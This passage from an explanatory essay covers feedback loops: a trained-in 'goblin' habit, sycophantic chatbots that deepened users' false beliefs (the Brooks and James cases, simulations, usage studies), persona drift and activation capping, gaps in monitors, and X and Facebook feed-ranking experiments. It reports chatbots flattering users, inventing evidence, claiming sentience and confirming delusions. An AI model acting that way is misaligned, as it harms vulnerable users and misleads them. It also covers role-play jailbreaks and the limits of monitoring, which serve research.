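OpenAI's staff traced the habit by counting words and comparing scores, and the company's account describes no inspection of the model's internals. This method worked well partly because "goblin" is easy to search for. A slight change in tone, with no distinctive word, would have been much harder to trace across datasets.

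Looking inside the model could have helped most in explaining why the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Perhaps the model has an internal feature for playful style that is active to some degree in many conversations, and the reward linked goblins to it. Work on formatting makes this plausible. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less of one element, such as bold type, its use of others, such as emoji and tables, often changed too, which suggests that many of their methods were acting on a broader style direction. A single anecdote also fits the idea. One reader of the goblin post reported that GPT-5.5 brought up goblins every other turn in a chat where the reader's instructions asked for a wry sense of humour.

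OpenAI already had a method that could have tested this. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the company compares a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning, starting with the features whose activations differ most. Researchers could have compared versions from before and after Nerdy training and checked whether the same feature had grown stronger both with and without the prompt. They could then have steered that feature to see whether it affected how often the model mentioned goblins.

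The goblin case has since inspired an experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins, each time under a different system prompt. One of the prompts was the first sentence of Nerdy's. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average activations under each prompt were from its average with no added prompt, which they treat as its default persona. The greater the distance, the more the habit later stayed confined to the prompt it was trained under. Across goblins and three other behaviours, the average correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Activations measured before training therefore partly predicted how far a habit would spread.

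The same experiments suggest that persona training spreads the goblin habit to other prompts much more when the model already mentions goblins by default. After training under a persona prompt alone, the model mentioned goblins in only 0.4% of its answers under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues also tried first training the model to mention goblins with no added prompt. That stage alone produced a rate of 46.4% under other prompts, and subsequent persona training raised it to 68.0%.

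In OpenAI's loop, reused answers might similarly have made goblins part of the default persona, so that later Nerdy training spread them more easily. This is speculative, because Zhao and colleagues taught small models by direct imitation, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also tested where a habit resides by replacing the trained model's activations at selected tokens with those of the untrained model. Where goblins had stayed confined to one prompt, replacing the activations at the system prompt sharply reduced them. In a model whose goblins had spread, the replacement worked at the tokens that introduce every reply. The same test on GPT-5.5 could have shown whether its habit had moved into the default persona.

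As with the flattering update, none of these methods would have pointed to the source of the habit without the training records, but internal features can help people search those records. Before training, Bhalla and colleagues used them to compare preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset and predict which groups of features would become more active. An audit like this might have flagged creature metaphors without anyone thinking to search for "goblin". The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes across the whole dataset, but only 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, so a habit that began under one rarely used personality would have been harder to catch.

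## Conversations that strengthen false beliefs

The flattery and the goblins both got into OpenAI's models through training. A user and a chatbot can also reinforce each other's errors during a conversation, without any change to the weights. In the reported cases, the user suggests an unusual idea, the chatbot endorses it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot endorses that too. After days or weeks of this, some people have become certain of things that are plainly false. The press often calls this "AI psychosis" or a "delusional spiral". It is a harmful form of the conversation loop, in which the user's beliefs change along with the text.

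### Two documented cases

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had been asking ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years before he asked it about pi in May 2025. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how the discussion moved on to the nature of mathematics and ChatGPT told Brooks that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. It later told him that his mathematics could break encryption, so he warned government authorities in Canada and the United States. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, and the episode lasted about three weeks. Brooks had no history of mental illness.

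He became less certain when the authorities didn't respond. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it acknowledged that none of it was real. A sycophantic chatbot would also agree with a user who had stopped believing, so this reply doesn't show that ChatGPT had become more reliable.

Around the same time, James, a man in upstate New York whom Michigan Public identifies only by his middle name, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive while discussing philosophy with it. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. His friends knew that he was excited about an AI project but not how absorbed he had become. He was still convinced when he read a New York Times article about Brooks and recognised his own story within a few paragraphs. In both cases, information from outside the conversation ended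 the belief.

OpenAI had already withdrawn its most flattering update when Brooks asked his question, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not see the scale of the problem at first. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of psychological distress.

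*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages using a list of 28 behaviours. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality and pasted it into several other conversations, so the pattern could continue even in a new chat.

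In the logs, users and chatbots endorsed each other's claims at great length. The logs can't show how much the flattery contributed to the harm, because everyone in the sample reported being harmed and many came from a support group. Without logs from similar users who were not harmed, it is hard to tell whether sycophancy in 80% of messages is unusual.

### A model of the loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether flattery could produce false certainty in someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation the claim is true, but the user starts out 50% confident. Each round of conversation has four steps:

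1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π, it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
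4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the bot chose its evidence impartially.

A piece of evidence against vaccines is more likely if they are dangerous (3/5) than if they are safe (2/5), so Bayes' rule multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. A message in favour of vaccines divides the odds by 1.5. Her belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number of messages she has received for and against vaccines.

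| Extra messages on one side | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Twelve extra messages take her from complete uncertainty to more than 99% confidence. The loop arises because her belief affects what she says next. After one message against vaccines, she is 60% confident that they are dangerous. This makes her more likely to say so in the next round, and a flattering bot will then support her opinion again.

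Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot (π = 0). The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it rose to 50% at π = 1, where the bot always flatters. Such a bot gives users no information about the world, so they become certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice early on, which is false for half of them and true for the other half.

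The same bot can therefore lead users to opposite beliefs. In ten sample conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood, although the bot followed one fixed rule and had no aim of persuading anyone of either. Someone who could read that rule perfectly would know π and could estimate what share of users would come to believe the falsehood. They couldn't predict which users would, because that depends on what each person says and what evidence comes up.

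The researchers also tested a bot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It misled some users too, but fewer than the flattering bot did at every level of π above zero. The difference is what matching the claims to the user's opinion adds to the effect of unreliable information.

### Truthful bots and informed users

Stopping the bot from making things up only partly solves the problem. When Chandra and colleagues limited the bot to true evidence but let it choose the piece that best supported the user, false certainty became less common but still increased with π. This is because the bot's choice skews the evidence the user sees. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can report supporting evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces points that way, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. An impartial bot would report such evidence only 40% of the time.

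Another remedy is to warn users. In another version of the model, the user knows that the bot may flatter her and tries to work out how often. This lowered the rate of false certainty considerably, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 the rate remained significantly higher than with an impartial bot. At higher values of π the rate fell, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the problem either. Informed users were misled more by a flattering bot that stated only facts than by one that made things up, probably because selective facts are harder to recognise as flattery. Brooks, too, eventually suspected that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, but his beliefs kept escalating for a time.

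The model shows that a user can become certain of something false without being foolish or mentally ill, but it gives little indication of how many real users are at risk. Its user has no source of information except the bot, whereas real people can ask a friend or open a newspaper. The model's user also gives every message the same weight, however many similar ones she has already seen. As a rough guide to π, Chandra and colleagues cite a study that found sycophancy in 50 to 70% of cases across leading models. That study used medical and mathematical questions, so its figures may not apply to a long conversation about someone's discoveries.

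### An experiment with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on people. They first considered a chatbot that draws its examples from whatever the user's hypothesis predicts. If h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew beforehand and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Average belief in each hypothesis across many users therefore stays the same. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis and becomes steadily more certain of it. A survey that reported only the average belief would not show this growing certainty.

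The researchers recruited 557 people online to play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. The players saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to find the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and between rounds the chatbot gave them another sequence. Many people in such games guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that increase by two". They learn nothing from a sequence like 8-10-12, which fits that guess, whereas 2-8-14 would show them that it is wrong. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

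| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Players who received random sequences found the rule five times as often, and those who didn't find it mostly became less sure of themselves, as they should have. The sequences that confirmed people's guesses were still valid examples of the rule, so this case resembles that of the simulated bot that misleads with true evidence.

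Because the researchers assigned players to the versions at random, this is good evidence that the choice of examples caused the difference. The confidence figures are somewhat harder to interpret because about 16% of the players who received random sequences dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The experiment also lasted only about five minutes, and players had nothing at stake in the number puzzle. It shows how a chatbot can make people overconfident, but a mistaken guess about even numbers is very different from what happened to Brooks.

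### How often it happens with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the pattern in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries of groups of similar chats. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk. One was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, which counted as severe if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information.

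About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one.

The summaries describe much the same process as the simulation. When Claude distorted reality, it most often did so by validating what the user already believed, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. In some chats it responded to claims of persecution or of a divine mission with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built further claims on each confirmation. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, the risk escalated as the conversations went on. It mostly stayed level when users asked Claude for moral verdicts on other people.

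These rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels. Severe ratings are so rare that if the model wrongly gave one to just one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one chat to the next or find out what the person did afterwards.

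### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' view of reality received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message they later regretted. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but ratings are less useful for detecting false beliefs because people who have adopted them tend to rate the conversations positively.

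Training directly on such ratings might reinforce the behaviour. To test whether Anthropic's own training would do so, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, such as requests for a moral verdict. They generated 32 answers to each and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of harmful ones, so the preference model avoided the bias in the raw ratings but did little to correct the problem. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

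Moderate or severe risk became more common in rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, so the new weights may have contributed, but the increase continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also have declined, making risky conversations a larger share of the total. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Comparing the old and new weights could have tested whether the new models caused the rise, but not the other explanations.

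In its summary of the study, Anthropic writes that sycophancy has declined across model generations, but that reducing it further is "necessary but not sufficient". Users often ask for the verdict they want and accept it without question, so their behaviour also helps strengthen false beliefs.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

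These figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Any population of that size includes people with psychosis or mania, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false positives to detect enough of the real cases.

The same publication contains some evidence that changing the model helps. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians and estimates that responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health. Clinicians who compared the two models found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. So the tendency to respond badly is at least partly in the weights, and training can reduce it. But OpenAI measured the quality of the responses, not what users came to believe. A psychiatrist who helped test GPT-5 told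 Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was better at recognising mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long chats.

### Persona drift in the activations

Internal inspection can detect part of this process as it happens. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied why chatbots sometimes slip out of their usual helpful character, a change they call persona drift. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, ranging from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average when the model answered normally, which gave a vector v, the Assistant Axis. The projection of the current activations h onto this vector, ⟨h, v⟩,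 measures how close the model is to its normal persona.

The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their normal persona when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about whether AI is conscious. Brooks and James both came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient, so their conversations probably included the kind of exchange that causes drift.

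The text of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. In one test, Qwen returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions. These results suggest that drift continues largely because the user's messages change in response to the chatbot's earlier replies, not just because the model has already started drifting.

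Drift also predicts harmful answers, though imprecisely. The researchers used 2,750 opening exchanges to put the models in different personas, then asked each a set of 440 harmful questions. Position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the normal persona, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

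To test whether drift causes harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented it with a technique they call activation capping. At several layers, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is a limit based on the model's usual range. If the projection is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it back to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

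They also tested capping on a staged delusional conversation. A simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen drifted far from its normal persona and told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and encouraged healthier behaviour. The replay is good evidence that the drift contributed to the harmful replies. But a real user would have answered the more cautious replies differently, so we can't tell from the replay whether capping would have changed anyone's beliefs.

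All three models are fairly small, and nobody has published the same measurements for ChatGPT or Claude. Behavioural tests suggest that leading models also drift, but to widely varying degrees. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 leading models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted substantially, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no measurable drift. The earlier finding that coding keeps models in character came from much shorter conversations, so it may not hold in long sessions. Compacting the earlier part of a session did not reliably reset the persona, but inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens brought all 23 models back towards their usual assistant manner.

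### What a monitor would miss

A company could track a model's position on the Assistant Axis during live conversations and step in when it drifts too far. This might well have given an early warning in a case like Brooks's. It would not catch every spiral, because a chatbot can flatter someone without leaving its normal persona. The simulated bot had no persona, and GPT-5.1 made people overconfident in an ordinary number game. Monitoring for sycophancy directly might work better, and researchers have found activation patterns for sycophancy in small models.

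Neither monitor would measure what the user believes. If a novelist and a person with delusions send identical text, the model's activations will be the same for both. Later messages may reveal the difference only if the user writes about it. A monitor that checks one chat at a time would also miss a belief that grows over several weeks of separate conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and proposes studying patterns across each user's conversations.

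Even a complete record of someone's chats would leave out much of what decides how the episode ends. James's friends didn't know how serious his project had become, and a newspaper article changed his mind. Brooks wrote to authorities who didn't answer, then consulted a chatbot from another company. OpenAI could have learned about these events only if the men had mentioned them to ChatGPT.

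## Feed ranking on X and Facebook

A social media feed can also influence people without anyone retraining a model, because how people respond to one set of posts affects which posts they see next. An experiment on X found political effects that may persist through the accounts people follow. A new ranking formula on Facebook reportedly changed what publishers and political parties wrote.

### From predictions to a feed

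When someone opens X's For You feed, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere on the platform. A model then estimates how the person would respond to each one. In its description of the system, X (2026) lists 15 possible responses, including liking the post, replying to it, following its author and reporting it. The software combines the estimates into a score,

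S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅,

where each p is the predicted probability of a response and each w is a coefficient that sets how much that response counts. X calls these coefficients weights, but they are settings in an ordinary formula, separate from the trained weights inside the model.

In 2023, a like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* By August 2026, X had cut the reply to 5 and a like still counted for 0.5. Here is how two invented posts would score if likes and replies were the only responses:

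| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | 2023 score | August 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 20% | 1% | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| Provocative question | 4% | 2% | 0.290 | 0.120 |

The predictions are the same, but the question ranks first under the 2023 coefficients and the dog under the later ones.

The user's response then affects later feeds. X's current model takes the user's recent likes, replies and shares as input, so a reply can change the next predictions while the model's weights θ stay fixed. Responses also affect future feeds through new follows and later retraining.

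### An invented example of drift

Suppose that a feed covers two topics, A and B, and that a user's interest in A is x, a number between 0 and 1. The ranking rule gives A the share

s = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

of the feed, so the user's preferred topic gets more than its proportional share. After each round, interest moves a fifth of the way towards what the feed showed:

new x = x + 0.2(s − x).

When a user's interest in topic A is x = 0.55, A gets about 59.9% of the feed, which raises the user's interest to 0.560. That raises A's share again. A user who starts at 0.45 gradually loses interest in A.

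| Round | User who starts at 0.55 | User who starts at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.957 | 0.043 |

As with the simulated flattering chatbot, one rule with no built-in preference leads similar users to opposite outcomes. To predict those outcomes, an engineer would need to know each user's starting point and how strongly exposure changes interest, as well as the rule.

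The effect of removing the rule depends on what replaces it. Suppose the engineers remove it after round 10, when the first user's interest is 0.75. If the new feed matches each user's interests (s = x), this user stays at 0.75. If it shows everyone equal amounts of A and B, the user's interest falls back to 0.70, then 0.66, and on towards 0.5. A chronological feed of followed accounts is closer to the first replacement, because the user may have chosen some of those accounts while the old rule was running.

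Real interests also depend on friends, work and news from elsewhere, so they need not become extreme. But recommendations can influence what people say they like. Li and Gao cite Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), who found that recommendations pulled people's ratings towards the system's predictions.

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period could learn to shift users towards interests that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a separate model to predict these shifts and penalised the recommender for causing unwanted ones. Someone still has to decide which shifts are unwanted, since people's interests also change for good reasons.

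### The X experiment

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how a real feed affects political views. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

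Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the For You feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had avoided it and of switching it off for people who were used to it. In each case, they compared the people who switched with similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
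|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching off had an effect of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off comparison included about three times as many people as the switch-on comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

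Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one. The shifts in opinion seemed to occur among Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the For You feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the For You feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. Political activists' share of posts was 5.9 points higher, while news organisations' share was 15.5 points lower, a drop of more than half.

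Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, the company's own study had already found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports an audit with 1,120 artificial accounts during the 2024 US election. It also found that the For You feed increased right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

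X's algorithm may favor conservative content without anyone having programmed it to do so. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever political content is engaging, which in this setting was more conservative. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but can't rule out others, because it compared whole feeds and did not vary the parts of the algorithm.

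### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues think that follow lists help explain why switching on the For You feed had an effect and switching it off did not. The For You feed shows people new accounts, some of which they follow. When they later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

To check this, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people moved to For You followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of people who stayed. The increase was especially clear for accounts of conservative political activists. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

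The researchers also compared what each group saw, or would have seen, in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher, a 60% increase, for people who had been moved to For You than for the other group. The chronological feed doesn't add posts from accounts people don't follow, so the difference suggests that people had changed whom they followed. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

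Because the researchers assigned feeds at random, this is good evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed. The evidence that these accounts sustained the change in opinion is weaker. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow or unfollow an activist, so the new follows could have partly resulted from changed opinions. They had follow lists for only about half the sample, and the chronological-feed comparison used the even smaller group who ran the browser extension.

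The evidence of persistence also comes from comparing two groups that had chosen different feeds beforehand, not from switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other measured differences, but people who deliberately turn the algorithm off may also react to it differently. A more direct test would return half of the newly exposed users to the chronological feed and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of that group. If follow lists sustain the effect, opinions should move back further among the users whose new follows were removed.

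### Experiments on Meta's platforms and on a re-ranked feed

An earlier experiment seemed to show that feed algorithms had little political effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes the experiment, which was run with Meta on more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The researchers moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

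The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and its results match those from the equivalent part of the X experiment. Its participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so any effect on whom they followed may have occurred before the study began. The null result would be the same if Meta's algorithms had never affected political attitudes. Only an experiment that switches the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it could distinguish these possibilities. Gauthier and colleagues call for such evidence from other platforms.

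Studies in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts fit the follow-list explanation somewhat better. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as recommended ones, and it reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. A similar 2020 study found a drop in support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down in participants' feeds and left the rest of the feed in place. After ten days, feelings towards the other party were about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale among participants who saw less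 of this content, and about 2 points colder among those who saw more.

This result differs from the 2023 X experiment, in which affective polarization did not change. Switching between entire feeds, as in that experiment, changes entertainment, news and politics at once, and some of these changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, concentrated on posts likely to affect feelings towards the other party. Their result shows that ranking can influence polarization, while the 2023 result suggests that X's usual ranking did not noticeably do so over seven weeks.

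### What X's published code can explain

X has published its ranking system in stages. In March 2023, a few months before the experiment, it released the main code, with some coefficients in a separate file, but not the trained ranking model or the data. An update in September 2025 added connections to Grok, the company's language model. In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten system in which a transformer derived from Grok ranks the posts. In May 2026, it added a small, trained two-layer version of this model that outsiders can run.

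The fullest release followed on 13 August 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, it included the coefficients then in use and the code for training and running the full model, with synthetic data for experiments. The coefficient for following an author is 4, eight times that for a like, so X now favours posts that are likely to win their authors new followers. This bears directly on the experiment's proposed mechanism, but X may not have favoured such posts in 2023, since the predicted responses that Li and Gao list for that year's model don't include following.

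Even published coefficients are easy to misread. The August release gives a coefficient of −234 for reporting a post and 0.5 for liking it, and some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that each coefficient multiplies the predicted probability that a viewer will respond that way, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. A report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so its coefficient has to be large for reports to matter.

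The published formula adds up predicted responses and has no term for a post's politics, but a reader can find possible causes of the conservative tilt elsewhere in the code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2023 releases multiplied the scores of posts from accounts that paid for a blue badge, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for others. If conservative activists were more likely to pay, this rule would have promoted them even though it doesn't refer to politics. Reading the code can suggest this explanation, but testing it would require data on who paid and how their posts scored.

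In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found a Grok label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for measurement, and they found nothing in the released code that used it for ranking. They could not tell what X's unreleased services did with it. They also found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release, and all 30 ranking coefficients had the placeholder value 0.0, so the release still did not show much of what decides the order of posts.

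Li and Gao used public code to rebuild the 2023 system and simulate how posts would spread, with data from the 2024 election to make the simulation realistic. Changing the coefficients did little to reduce the exposure of posts linking to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back posts unless they were likely to attract enough replies and quotes worked better. In their data, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with unreliable posts and 46.4% of engagement with reliable ones. The simulation isolates the effect of the scoring rule, but because its users are simulated, it can't show how real people's opinions or follow lists would change.

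With access to the full trained model, researchers could score matched posts with and without a blue badge, or search the activations for patterns connected with political content and test whether these raise the predicted chance of a reply. Such tests might explain why the feed recommended a certain activist, but they wouldn't show whether the user kept following that activist or changed their mind about Ukraine. Explaining the recommendation would also require the version of the model that ran in 2023. Musk said that year that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but X has published its code only a few times.

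Outsiders also can't confirm that the public code matches what X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Twitter published its formula in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen noticed that replies were the most important signal. In a post quoted in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, he called this very similar to Facebook's "MSI", or "meaningful social interactions". Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thoughtful engagement, but Facebook's experience suggests that users can also get replies by making people angry.

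In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family, over those that people viewed passively. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked internal documents. The company's internal system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30 points. The points also depended on how closely the people involved were connected. Facebook presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, but the documents show that staff were also worried about people commenting and posting less.

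Authors could see which of their posts now did well. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were succeeding while more wholesome ones did poorly. One successful post, a list of things that white people supposedly say, drew thousands of comments, many from people arguing. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

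This is a surroundings loop that runs through authors:

1. The formula rewards posts that attract comments.
2. Angry or divisive posts attract many comments, so more people see them.
3. Publishers and parties notice this and write more such posts.
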